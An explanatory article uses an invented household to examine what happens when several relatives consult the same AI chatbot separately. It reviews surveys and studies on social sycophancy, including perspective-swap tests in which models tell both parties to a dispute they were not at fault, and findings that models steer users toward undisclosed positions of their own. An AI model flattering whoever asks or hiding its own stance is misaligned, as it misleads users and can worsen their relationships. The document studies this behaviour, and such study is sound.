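# When several members of one household consult the same AI separately

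## What happens when people who live together ask the same AI separately?

People use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for recipes and office work, and also for matters they share with someone at home, including a diagnosis, a quarrel, or a decision about money or children. Two members of a household can each consult the same chatbot about such a matter in private, and neither sees what the other asked or what the chatbot answered.

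The following household is invented. Ana is 31 and has epilepsy. Some weeks ago she stopped taking her medication because of the side effects, and she has told nobody. Her partner, Ben, relies on her to drive their son. Her mother, Carol, wants her to move back home. All three use the same chatbot on separate accounts.

Ana asks how long the side effects will take to fade now that she is off the tablets. Ben describes a crowded week, writes that Ana's epilepsy is under control, and asks for a rota of school runs. Carol writes that her daughter looks exhausted and asks how to persuade her to come home. Only Ana has told the AI the fact that matters most to all three, that she has stopped taking her anti-seizure medicine. Stopping it makes seizures more likely, and a seizure while driving could kill her and her son. Given what Ben wrote, the AI could reasonably suggest a rota that has Ana driving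 their son to school.

Ana is the absent party in both Ben's and Carol's conversations, because they are about her but she takes no part in them. What she wrote about her tablets is a confidence, something one household member tells the AI and does not want another to learn.

### One model, many sessions

The three of them use "the same AI" only in the sense that the same model answers each of them. A company trains a model, which sets the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and then runs that model for all its customers at once. Within each conversation, or session, the model works only from the text of that conversation and whatever memory the product loads into it. Many products also store information about an account and load it into later sessions on that account. This account memory can connect what Ana typed on Monday with what she types on Thursday, but it does not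 connect her sessions with Ben's unless the product links their accounts.

A family doctor who treats all three will remember what Ana said on Monday when Ben comes in on Tuesday, and has to decide what to do with that knowledge, even if professional rules forbid repeating it. In Ben's session, the chatbot has no access to what Ana said. But it has the same name and manner in all three conversations, so it is easy to imagine a single adviser who has heard everyone.

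Some families share an account instead, with several people using one login, so the product mixes their chats and memory. If Ana had typed her question there, it would appear in the chat list that Ben scrolls through. Others share a voice device, such as a kitchen speaker, which anyone in the room can talk to or overhear. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about a third of US adults have a smart speaker. A speaker has to identify who is talking to keep each person's requests separate, and it can get this wrong.

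Separate accounts keep each person's sessions apart, but they do little to stop a partner from reading the chats on an unlocked phone. Haupt (2026) reported in *The New Relationship Minefield* that people were discovering painful secrets in their partners' AI chats.

### The single-user assumption

Most chatbots are designed on the single-user assumption, which is that an assistant has one user and needs to track only that person's goals, facts and permissions. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces this assumption to several layers of the technology. Older dialogue systems treated a conversation as an exchange between one person and one machine, and language models largely inherited that structure.

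Chat software passes a conversation to the model as a series of labelled blocks, and the standard format has only one label, "user", for whatever a human contributes. If Ana and Ben take turns typing on one phone, both people's messages get that label. The model can tell them apart only if they write their names in or if the content shows who is writing.

Training adds to this. Developers first train a model on example conversations to give the user a suitable reply. They then refine it with preference data, typically by having people compare candidate replies and training the model towards the ones they prefer. Chen and colleagues point out that this commonly reduces feedback to a single overall score, with no separate scores for people who want different things. In the case of Ana's family, someone rating a reply to Ben would see only a request for a rota and a tidy rota, and would have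 no reason to mark it down for the missing tablets.

The assumption does no harm when someone asks for a recipe or a spreadsheet, but it matters when the reply affects someone else. Researchers use the word "principal" for a person whose instructions and interests the AI is meant to serve, and Ben is the only family member who is a principal in his session. Ana and the boy will be affected by the result, but the AI has only Ben's description of them.

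### What researchers have studied so far

Chen and colleagues conducted a scoping review of what happens when assistants built for one user come to involve other people. A scoping review charts what a field has studied without pooling results into one estimate. The team searched five computing databases for work from January 2022 to September 2026, screened 3,470 titles and abstracts, read 237 papers in full and kept 48. They found ten more through Google Scholar and the papers' citations, for a total of 58. To qualify, a paper had to concern an assistant organised around one user, show at least one other person becoming involved, and trace a risk to that involvement.

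The reviewers found five pathways by which other people become involved:

- Several people use the same assistant, together or at different times.
- One person's assistant writes to, negotiates with or acts towards somebody else.
- Separate accounts rely on common machinery behind the scenes, such as a shared cache or memory store.
- Information about a non-user enters through the user's messages, emails or documents.
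- Microphones and cameras pick up whoever happens to be nearby.

Ana's family fits none of these neatly. The closest match is information about a non-user, since Ben's session contains claims about Ana. But Ana is also a user, and her own session contains claims about Ben. The pathway for separate accounts with common machinery covers people in her position, though the studies there deal mainly with data leaking between accounts. In the invented household, no data leaks, and the trouble arises because the sessions are separate.

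The reviewers drew 118 "risk instances" from the 58 studies and sorted them into five domains. An instance is the smallest traceable case in which a single-user assistant came to involve another person and a risk followed. The household illustrations in the table are invented.

| Risk domain | Instances | What it might look like at Ana's |
|---|---|---|
| Information crossing from one person to another | 52 | Ben finds Ana's question about her tablets on a shared account |
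| Confusion over who may give instructions or use resources | 21 | Carol gets an assistant linked to Ana's calendar to cancel an appointment |
| Mistakes about who is speaking, or when to reply | 20 | The kitchen speaker stores Carol's remark under Ana's name |
| Failures in coordinating a group task | 17 | A family rota leaves out one person's constraint |
| Strain on relationships and social situations | 8 | Ana deletes her chats because Ben might look |

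In a study of shared accounts that Chen and colleagues include, people expected the other users to look at their chats, so they left out sensitive details, edited their prompts, moved to private accounts or, like Ana, deleted their history. Some private prompts about a disagreement were later used in a confrontation between the people involved.

Only six of the 118 instances concern households and seven concern healthcare and care, while 31 concern companies and other organisations. These categories can overlap, and some of the eight instances about shared accounts or conversations may also involve families, but the imbalance is large. The method probably explains part of it, because the search terms included "bystander", "multi-user" and "shared account" but no word for family, couple, spouse or carer, and the five databases cover computing, not medicine or psychology. The field is also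 very young, as 38 of the 58 papers date from 2026, and 30 were preprints.

The reviewers warn that their counts measure what researchers have written about, not how often things go wrong at home. The review also can't weigh harm against benefit, because it included only papers that described a risk. Studies of Ana's exact situation, in which several relatives ask separately about one matter, are even scarcer, so most of what anyone can say about it has to come from simulations and from research on single users and workplaces.

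### How many people ask

The use of AI for health questions is better documented. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI in the past year for information or advice about their physical or mental health. HealthDay (2026) reported a figure of one in four from a West Health-Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. In June, KFF's *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026) found that monthly use of AI for health information had risen to 29%, from 17% two years earlier.

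The KFF survey in the spring asked people about their own health, so it would count Ana but miss Carol, who is asking about someone else's. Privacy is one reason a person like Ana might turn to a chatbot. In the survey, 36% of those who had used AI for health said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately.

Figures on relationship advice vary far more, mostly because the survey questions differ. Gottfried and colleagues found that one in ten US adults use chatbots for emotional support. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 internet-using adults in May 2026 for the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the centre's report on the survey, classes 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users", a broad category that includes anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement in the past six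 months. Within that group, 29% had talked to an AI about problems in their personal relationships and 31% had used it to explore major family issues, which in each case is roughly 8% of all adults who use the internet. Of the AI companion users, 39% had told an AI things that they would not tell other people, but only 31% had a lot of trust, or complete trust, that their conversations were private.

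Commercial surveys report very different rates of AI use for relationship problems. CMOtech US's *AI in love lives* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 US adults in relationships by the company Use Postal. According to Global Dating Insights, 9% of them had turned to AI to avoid arguments with their partner. In a survey of 1,000 married Americans by the relationship website Marriage.com, 44% had used an AI tool for relationship issues, the radio station KLAQ reported. Marriage.com's headline, *2026 Marriage Survey Finds 64% of Couples Turn to AI Relationship Advice*, overstates the finding. The 64% had searched online for marriage help before talking to their partner, which need not involve AI, and the respondents were individuals, not couples.

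The safest estimate seems to be that around one adult in ten uses AI for advice on relationships, and about three times as many use it for health advice. Therapists' impressions suggest that use for relationships is rising. The psychotherapist Elinor Harvey described a sharp increase over six months in clients who mention AI when discussing their relationships, according to *Turning to ChatGPT for relationship advice could push couples further apart* (2026), a summary of reporting in The Independent.

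None of these surveys interviewed two members of the same household, and nobody seems to have published one that did. If partners' habits were unrelated, KFF's 32% would mean that in roughly one couple in ten, both partners had asked an AI about their health within the year. Partners tend to be close in age, and younger adults use AI more, so the true share is probably higher. But it would include couples in which one asked about a knee and the other about insomnia, and how often both ask about the same thing is unknown.

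People who live together and consult an AI separately will often use the same product. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT, compared with about a quarter who use Gemini, the next most popular.

### Couples who asked separately

First-hand accounts of both partners asking separately are rare. The clearest is in Mashable's *Can ChatGPT really help you win an argument with your partner?* (2025). "Samantha", a 24-year-old in a five-year relationship, began using ChatGPT during conflicts with her partner, who is not a native English speaker. She vented to it and then asked how to express herself calmly. Her partner was separately asking it about the same arguments, and the two received very different feedback.

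To fix this, they put both accounts into one session. Samantha typed her side of the problem as "partner A", then handed the phone to her partner, who gave his side as "partner B". The chat format has no such labels, so they added them by hand. She told Mashable that their arguments became constructive rather than explosive, and that they eventually no longer needed the chatbot. All of this is Samantha's recollection. The article does not include any of the conflicting answers, so readers cannot tell whether the two described the same events or how much the answers differed.

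Jaya, 26, interviewed in the same article, had anticipated the problem. She uses ChatGPT to navigate conflict with the man she is dating and has not told him, partly because he might start doing the same. She worried that it would agree with everything he said and that he would take its agreement at face value. She had already learned to tell it to argue the other side because, she said, it otherwise told her what she wanted to hear.

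More often, the published stories involve one person who consults the AI and another who hears about it afterwards. For *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages*, Dupré spoke to more than a dozen people who said that chatbots had played a key part in the end of a long relationship. Most of them describe a spouse who consulted ChatGPT alone and then brought them its verdicts. These accounts provide little evidence about what happens when both partners ask.

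One couple, by contrast, tried it together. In Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025), an NPR reporter recorded a tense conversation with her boyfriend, David, uploaded the transcript to ChatGPT and asked for its view. The transcript included what both of them said, but she wrote all the prompts. ChatGPT described her as carrying the emotional labour, and did so again when she pressed for more balance. David wanted to know why she got credit for "clear communication". She got a reply she found accurate only after she told the chatbot to avoid blame, pasted in a message from David and asked what was missing on her own end.

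## Why do they get different answers?

Samantha and her partner could not tell why ChatGPT gave them different feedback about the same arguments. There are at least five possible causes. A model's output varies randomly. They may have supplied different facts, and they may have used different words or languages. Each told the story from their own viewpoint. The model may also have taken sides, favouring each person because that person was the one asking. Researchers count side-taking as a form of social sycophancy, a model's tendency to protect the user's self-image even when the user deserves criticism.

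Some differences are appropriate because the people asking face different decisions. Ana has to decide what to do about her tablets and Ben has to decide who drives on Tuesday, so even an adviser that knew everything would give them different answers. It might urge Ana to ring her doctor and not drive until she has, and suggest that Ben line up a second driver.

The AI is at fault when it gives opposite verdicts to two people who describe the same events. Suppose Ben promised to collect their son from school on Thursday and forgot. The school rang Ana, who had to leave work early, and the couple quarrelled that evening. Both later describe what happened accurately to the AI and ask who was in the wrong. If it tells Ana that Ben let her down and tells Ben that he did nothing wrong, one of those answers is mistaken.

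The experiments that try to separate these causes give models written scenarios, many of which come from a single internet forum. None of the experiments followed two real partners.

### Random variation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less probable ones. An early choice affects everything after it, so a reply that begins "You had every right" will probably continue differently from one that begins "You were both tired". So Ana could send the same question twice and get different advice.

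*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested how often chance changes a model's verdict. It used 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were at fault. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) judged every post three times. Each time, they had to blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96% of posts, and DeepSeek, the least consistent of the four, did so on 87%.

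The variation occurred mostly in close calls. When a model's verdict on a post changed between runs, small edits to the post were also more likely to change it. Chance could therefore explain why Ana and Ben got different answers about a quarrel in which both behaved a little badly, but it is a poor explanation when one of them plainly broke a promise. Either of them can check whether the answer varies by chance by asking the same question again in a new session.

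### Different facts

People in real households probably get different answers most often because they supply different facts, though nobody seems to have measured this. Ben's rota has Ana driving because he wrote that her epilepsy was under control. Account memory can make the answers differ more by adding what each person said in earlier sessions.

In discussing how to measure sycophancy, *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) points out that a model that changes its answer when it gets new evidence is working as intended. But people mix evidence with persuasion. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this by adding one short remark to each post, such as "They've done this kind of thing before" or "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing". These remarks changed 10.8% of verdicts, only slightly more than would be expected by chance. Some of the changes may have been reasonable, because a history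 of bad behaviour is relevant if true, though the model can't check whether it is.

The models became slightly more likely to blame the narrator when the narrator added "I don't think I did anything wrong here", so they did not simply agree with whoever sounded sure. In one post, a man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of a cup of Earl Grey because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. After the researchers replaced his closing question with that sentence, three of the four switched to blaming him, and Claude's explanation described him as "paternalistic".

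### Wording and language

Trivial changes in wording matter little. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva deleted a sentence, added an irrelevant one, or changed an irrelevant detail such as the weather, 7.5% of verdicts changed, which is within the range of chance.

Grammar alone does not seem to matter much either. For *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 short prompts about romantic problems and recast each one as a statement, a conditional, a question and a command. They found no systematic effect of grammatical form on how sycophantic GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash were. Their dataset also contains "flipped" prompts, which keep the same speaker but are reworded to take for granted that the speaker is right. These prompts do not present the other partner's side, so the study does not test what happens when two partners ask separately. Having the same speaker argue harder made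 more difference than grammar, and the gap grew after a follow-up question.

The assumptions in a question have a larger effect. "Why does Ben never pull his weight?" presupposes that he doesn't. *SWAYed by False Premises* tested such presuppositions on six models, using moral judgments, preferences and debate questions, and found that the models' judgments moved towards what the wording assumed. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,777 statements from an advice forum that rest on an unsupported assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". Models did not challenge the assumption in 86% of cases.

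The largest effect that van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured came from the kind of answer requested. In their main test, the model had to give a verdict and then explain it. Asking for the explanation first changed 23% of verdicts on the same posts. When the researchers sent only the post, with no request for a verdict, 55% of the outcomes changed. The share of replies blaming only the narrator fell from 38% to 9%, and about a fifth of replies gave no verdict. Most of the free-form replies offered support and practical suggestions instead. The 55% is rough because a second model had to translate these replies into verdicts, and human checkers agreed with each other on the exact category only two-thirds of the time. They agreed 89% of the time on whether a reply held the narrator at least partly responsible.

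People in the same household could easily get different answers because they ask for different things. If Ana types "Who was in the wrong, me or Ben?" and Ben types "Rough evening, Ana's furious with me", she has asked for a judgment and he has invited comfort. Their replies could seem to contradict each other even if the model doesn't tend to take sides.

Samantha's partner is not a native English speaker, and partners in many households might write to an AI in different languages. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, translated 600 advice-site questions about work, friends, relationships and family into twelve languages. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered each question in two ways. In the first, the model read and answered the question in another language, such as Korean, and the researchers translated the answer into English.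 In the second, the model answered the English question in English but was told to respond as a native Korean speaker would.

The two methods led to different recommendations as well as different phrasing. Asked about a boyfriend who always says "I didn't mean to" when criticised, GPT-5.5 recommended a less confrontational approach when it worked in Korean, but confrontation when it played a Korean speaker in English. Across the whole study, the English role-play favoured confrontation more often and gave less concrete guidance. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because only one method involved role-play. It also doesn't show which advice would suit Korean speakers better. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that a couple who ask the same question in two languages will get the same advice.

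### The narrator's viewpoint

"I forgot to collect our son" reads differently from "a man forgot to collect his son", even when the facts are the same. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had another model rewrite the posts in the third person without changing the conflict, 27% of verdicts changed. Rewriting them in the first person without the forum's slang and conventions changed 21%. Both figures are well above chance.

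Verdicts blaming one person became less common, and those blaming both or neither became more common. These changes didn't consistently help the narrator, which is surprising if one expects models to side with them.

Viewpoint may matter more when there are few facts to go on. For *What Did They Mean?* (2026), Yuan, Han and colleagues wrote 24 prompts about ambiguous behaviour, such as a supervisor who has turned cold for no stated reason. Half were in the first person and half described a comparable situation in the third. GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash each answered all 24. The models built on the narrator's own interpretation in 13 of the 36 first-person replies (36%) and 7 of the 36 third-person replies (19%). The study was small, and one person did the coding.

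For a household, it matters more that only 9 of the 72 replies left the uncertainty in place. The rest settled on an explanation or recommended an action that made sense only if a particular explanation was true. If Ben and Carol each ask why Ana has been so quiet lately, each will probably get a coherent account of her mood. Neither account is likely to mention the tablets, and the two may not match.

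Newer models seem less sensitive to viewpoint. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had four models judge posts from the same Reddit forum, both in the original first person and in a neutral third-person version. They used posts where the top comment had blamed the narrator. A case scored 1 if the model was easier on the narrator in the first-person version, 0 if it was harder, and ½ if there was no difference, so an average above 0.5 means the model favours people who tell their own story. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56.

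This is good evidence against a general bias towards the first person in those three models, but it has two limits. First, the score measures the net shift, so a model that was easier on the narrator in 20% of cases and harder in another 20% would also average 0.5, despite changing its verdict in 40% of them. Second, the third-person version retells the narrator's own account, so if Ben's message leaves out that he had promised to collect the boy, the third-person version will too. To find out whether the AI would tell Ana and Ben opposite things, someone has to give it Ana's account as well.

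### The perspective swap

A perspective swap tests a model by describing the same dispute once from each party's side and comparing the verdicts. If exactly one party is at fault, a consistent model will clear one and blame the other. If it clears both, it has contradicted itself, and we can see that without deciding which party was right.

Imagine 100 disputes, each with exactly one party at fault. An adviser affirms the innocent party 90% of the time and the party at fault 50% of the time, and its two answers are independent. It affirms the innocent party in 90 disputes. In half of those (45), it also affirms the party at fault, so both hear that they did nothing wrong. In the other 45, only the innocent party hears this. In the remaining 10 disputes, the adviser wrongly blames the innocent party. It affirms the party at fault in 5 of them and neither party in the other 5.

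The table compares this adviser with one that does not favour the person asking but gets 10% of its answers wrong, whoever asks.

| Who hears "you were not at fault"? | Affirms the right party 90%, the wrong party 50% | Affirms the right party 90%, the wrong party 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties | 45 | 9 |
| Only the party in the right | 45 | 81 |
| Only the party in the wrong | 5 | 1 |
| Neither party | 5 | 9 |

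If someone tested only the party in the right, the two advisers would look identical, since both affirm that person 90% of the time. The swap shows the difference because an adviser that makes random mistakes blames both people as often as it clears both, while one that takes sides clears both far more often.

The first adviser's approval is also weak evidence. That adviser tells 140 people that they were not at fault, which is true of 90 of them, or 64%. For the second adviser, it is true of 90 out of 100. If Ben reports that the AI agreed with him, how much that should count depends on how often the AI would also have agreed with Ana.

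Real answers may not be independent, because some disputes are easier to judge than others. But with rates of 90% and 50%, the first adviser must still give between 40 and 50 double affirmations, so the general picture would be the same.

### What happened when researchers swapped the sides

The best-known version of this test is part of ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues' benchmark for social sycophancy. They took 1,591 Reddit posts in which the forum's consensus was that the narrator was not at fault, and used GPT-4o to rewrite each one from the point of view of the person in the wrong. They then gave eleven models both versions in separate requests and asked only whether the narrator was at fault.

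On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of the disputes, close to the invented adviser's 45%, but the rate varied widely between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash cleared both parties 15% of the time, GPT-5 22%, GPT-4o 40% and the small open model Llama-3-8B 68%. The researchers ran these tests between March and September 2025, so the 48% is a historical average. Seven of the eleven models were also open-weight models that most people at home would not have used.

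In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang checked the rewritten posts and found that 52% had lost important details. If the rewrite drops the fact that Ben had promised to collect his son, a model that clears Ben is judging a different story, and its answer may be reasonable. When Wang kept only the pairs whose rewrites were faithful, the measured rate of double affirmation fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial. Wang also found that DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, cleared both sides in 49% of cases, while DeepSeek V3 did so in 66%.

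The audit shows that ELEPHANT partly measured the effect of missing facts. People also leave facts out when they describe their own quarrels, so a real couple could get contradictory verdicts more often than a controlled test would suggest, even from a model that takes sides less.

Another possible objection is that the models had only two verdicts to choose from. A model that judged neither person to have done anything seriously wrong would have to clear both, and the test would count that as sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing disputes in which the forum had picked a side. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that "no one at fault" was the least stable verdict when they edited a post, so some of the double affirmations may well have come from mild disputes.

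Nearly all such tests use an API, which lets programmers send requests directly to a model, but Ana and Ben would use the app. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, therefore ran 1,000 of the ELEPHANT pairs through both. In April and May 2026, they submitted each post to the app three times, in a new conversation each time. The figures are the percentage of disputes in which the model told both parties they were not at fault.

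| Model | Through the API | In the consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

For three of the four products, the app cleared both sides much more often than the API did. Chance explains little of this, because the three app runs gave the same result for 91% of the disputes. Companies add instructions, safety filters and other features to their apps. Klem and Peters suggest that instructions to be warm and supportive may be responsible, but their study could not identify the cause. DeepSeek's app cleared both sides less often than its API did, and the reason is unknown.

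The app column is the relevant one for a household, and its rates range from about one in five to one in two. Klem and Peters used the original ELEPHANT pairs, so Wang's finding about lost details probably applies to their figures too, and the true rates on identical facts may be lower. The differences between app and API are more reliable because both received the same posts.

The same reasoning applies to opinions, where nobody is at fault. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) told Llama-3-8B that the user held a view, asked whether it agreed, and then repeated the test with the opposite view. The model agreed 90% of the time when the user said books are better than films, and usually disagreed when the user said the reverse, so it had a fairly stable preference for books and wasn't simply flattering the user. On seven other topics, including cats versus dogs and tea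 versus coffee, it agreed with both opposing views, on average 93% of the time.

Buchan found almost none of this on settled facts. The model agreed with claims such as "the Earth is flat" less than 6% of the time. This result comes from one small, older model, and the main prompt asked it to answer like a friend having a casual chat, which may have encouraged it to agree. Still, it suggests that the risk is greatest for matters of taste and judgment, which many household quarrels are about.

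### When both get the model's own opinion

An answer isn't neutral just because Ana and Ben both get it. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) studied how far models push people towards the models' own positions. They asked six models 220 questions with no agreed answer, on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and how much authority AI should have. First they forced each model to pick a side and treated that choice as its own position. Then, in new sessions, a user who leaned one way or the other asked for help thinking the question through.

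Two other AI models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with a positive score meaning that it favoured the side the model had picked. For each pair of replies, the average of the two replies' scores measures how strongly the model's own position comes through, and half the difference between them measures how far the replies follow the user.

Carol wants Ana to move home. Suppose Ana leans towards staying put, and the model also picks staying when forced to choose. If Ana's reply scores +4 and Carol's scores −4, the average is 0 and half the difference is 4, so each woman gets her own view back. If both replies score +4, the average is 4 and half the difference is 0, so both get the model's view.

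On public policy questions, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly followed the user. Grok 4.6 pushed its own position more. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. All the models pushed their own positions hardest on moral dilemmas, which are closer to household disputes than public policy is.

When a user leaned against the side the model had picked, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user leaned the same way as the model. Of the replies that criticised the user's position, 85% did not mention that the model had a view of its own. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed a view most often, in 42% of such replies, and Muse never did.

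If a couple compare the AI's answers and find that they match, they know that it is consistent but not that it weighed both their interests fairly, because the same undisclosed preference may have shaped both answers.

### Why training on approval is thought to produce side-taking

The usual explanation begins with the preference data that developers use to refine a model. Someone comparing two replies to Ben's account of Thursday evening has only his side, and Ana never rates the replies. A comforting reply may seem kinder and more helpful than a question about what he had promised. Even if raters choose the comforting reply only slightly more often, training on many thousands of such comparisons could make the model comfort users habitually.

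Sharma and colleagues (2024), cited by Choi and colleagues, found that human raters, and models trained on their ratings, often preferred sycophantic replies to truthful ones that corrected the user. Cheng and colleagues examined 1,445 requests for advice in three preference datasets. Of the replies people preferred, 38% validated the user's feelings or perspective, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. The preferred replies were also a little more likely to be vague or hedged. Accepting the user's framing made no significant difference to whether a reply was preferred.

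These gaps are small, and finding them in the data doesn't prove that they caused the behaviour. A training experiment in the same paper provides stronger evidence that they did. Before the training, Llama-3-8B validated people who asked for general advice 59 percentage points more often than human advisers did. The researchers then trained it on pairs of replies in which the less validating one was marked as preferred whenever human advisers had not validated the user. After the training, the model validated people 12 points less often than humans did. Changing which replies are preferred can therefore greatly change the behaviour. The same method did not work for accepting the user's framing, which suggests that approval only partly explains that problem.

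Pradhan and colleagues found that Ministral almost always sided with the user on public policy. But a simple statistical classifier, reading the numbers inside the model while it processed the request, could identify with 88% accuracy which side the model itself would pick, against a baseline of 53%. This suggests that the model still represented its own position internally, and that something it learned in training kept that position out of the reply.

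Telling a model not to be sycophantic doesn't work reliably. *SWAYed by False Premises* reports that such an instruction can make sycophancy worse. When Cheng and colleagues asked models to be less validating or less vague "when it is appropriate", the models tended to apply the instruction to nearly every reply or to hardly any. Buchan tried to suppress agreement by altering a model's internal numbers. Agreement on matters of taste fell sharply, but the model also became less likely to agree that the Earth is round.

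### Warmer tone, same verdict

Some of what researchers have counted as side-taking is only politeness. Suppose the AI tells Ben, "It's easy to lose track in a week like that, but you had promised, and Ana had to leave work because of it." It tells Ana, "You were right to expect him to be there." The AI has given them the same verdict, that Ben should have been there, but if Ben read out only the first half of his reply, they would think it had backed them both.

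Isley and colleagues argue that common measures of social sycophancy fail to distinguish such replies from real deference. They took human comments that told a Reddit poster "you were in the wrong" and had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite them in a more receptive style, one that acknowledges the other person's perspective while still disagreeing. The verdict stayed the same in 98% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored as much more sycophantic. In a separate experiment, 200 people compared original replies with receptive versions. They rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them. This held even among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong.

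Klem and Peters used GPT-4o to score the measures that depend on tone. In their own checks, it classified 53% of a sample of replies as accepting the user's framing, while two people who read the same replies classified 31% and 36% that way. This is another reason to treat high scores for validation, vagueness or framing as weak evidence that an AI would tell two partners opposite things.

The objection applies much less to the perspective swap, because the models had to answer with only a verdict, which leaves no room for tone. An app that clears both Ana and Ben in that format has contradicted itself. The newest models might do better, since the three that showed no net shift in Isley and colleagues' test are more recent than those in the app comparison. But that test used only one party's account and hasn't been run on Klem and Peters's models, so the two sets of results can't show whether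 side-taking has declined.

Warmth can also turn into deference. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, meaning it judged people more leniently when they told their own story. Gemini 3.7 Flash went from 0.49 to 0.54. The researchers then had each model write its answer first and then rewrite it in a more receptive style without changing the judgment. Both models became much more receptive, and their scores stayed close to where they started, at 0.48 and 0.50.

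## What does one-sided advice do to people and their relationships?

Suppose Ben's app tells him that anyone might have forgotten the school pickup in a week like his, and Ana's tells her that she had every right to be furious. This could easily happen, since the consumer apps in Klem and Peters's test cleared both parties in a fifth to nearly half of disputes. Whether it does any damage depends on whether one of them apologises or each waits for the other to do it.

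*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence, from three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Cheng also led the work on ELEPHANT. *Science* published the paper on 26 March 2026. An earlier version with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contained two of the three experiments. In all three, one person in a conflict received the treatment, and the researchers measured that person's thoughts and intentions straight afterwards.

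### Flattering advice against disapproving advice

In the first experiment, 804 people each read one of four conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum and imagined that they had written the post. Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had disagreed. Some participants read a reply that defended the writer's behaviour, and others read one that agreed with Reddit. Both groups then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict and rated how far they had been in the right. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves so that it wouldn't happen again. The average of these three ratings measured willingness to repair.

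In the second experiment, 801 people read the same conflicts and replies, but some were told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had.

The third is closer to Ana and Ben's situation, because people discussed conflicts of their own. Cheng and colleagues recruited 1,713 people and kept those who remembered a conflict much like one of four examples, such as upsetting a partner by going to an ex's art show without mentioning it. After attention checks, 800 remained. Each discussed the conflict with a version of GPT-4o in an eight-round live chat. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

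The table shows the estimated effect of flattering advice compared with disapproving advice. The figures are points on a scale from 1 to 7, except for trust, which was rated from 0 to 7.

| Outcome | First hypothetical experiment | Second hypothetical experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
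| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Wish to return for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25% higher on being in the right and about 10% lower on willingness to repair the relationship. They were also 13% more inclined to use the model again. The effects on judgment were much larger in the hypothetical experiments, perhaps because people hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about a stranger's.

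The messages to the other person differed similarly, with 75% including an apology or admission of fault after disapproving advice, compared with 50% after flattering advice. People were instructed to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, which may have pushed them to pick a side more firmly than they would in a real message.

The first experiment also varied the tone of the reply. A warm, chatty version affected people's judgments no more than a machine-like one. The verdict influenced people rather than the tone, which fits the distinction Isley and colleagues draw between warmth and deference.

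### The other person drops out of the conversation

Cheng and colleagues also counted how often the model mentioned the other person in the live chats, using GPT-4o to label each reply. Two experts checked samples of the labels and mostly agreed with them. Apart from the fixed opening and the closing thank-you, the flattering model mentioned anyone other than the user less often than the disapproving one did. Fewer than 10% of its replies raised how the other person might see things. In a chat like that, Ben would hear mostly about his own difficult week and little about what it was like for Ana to leave work early.

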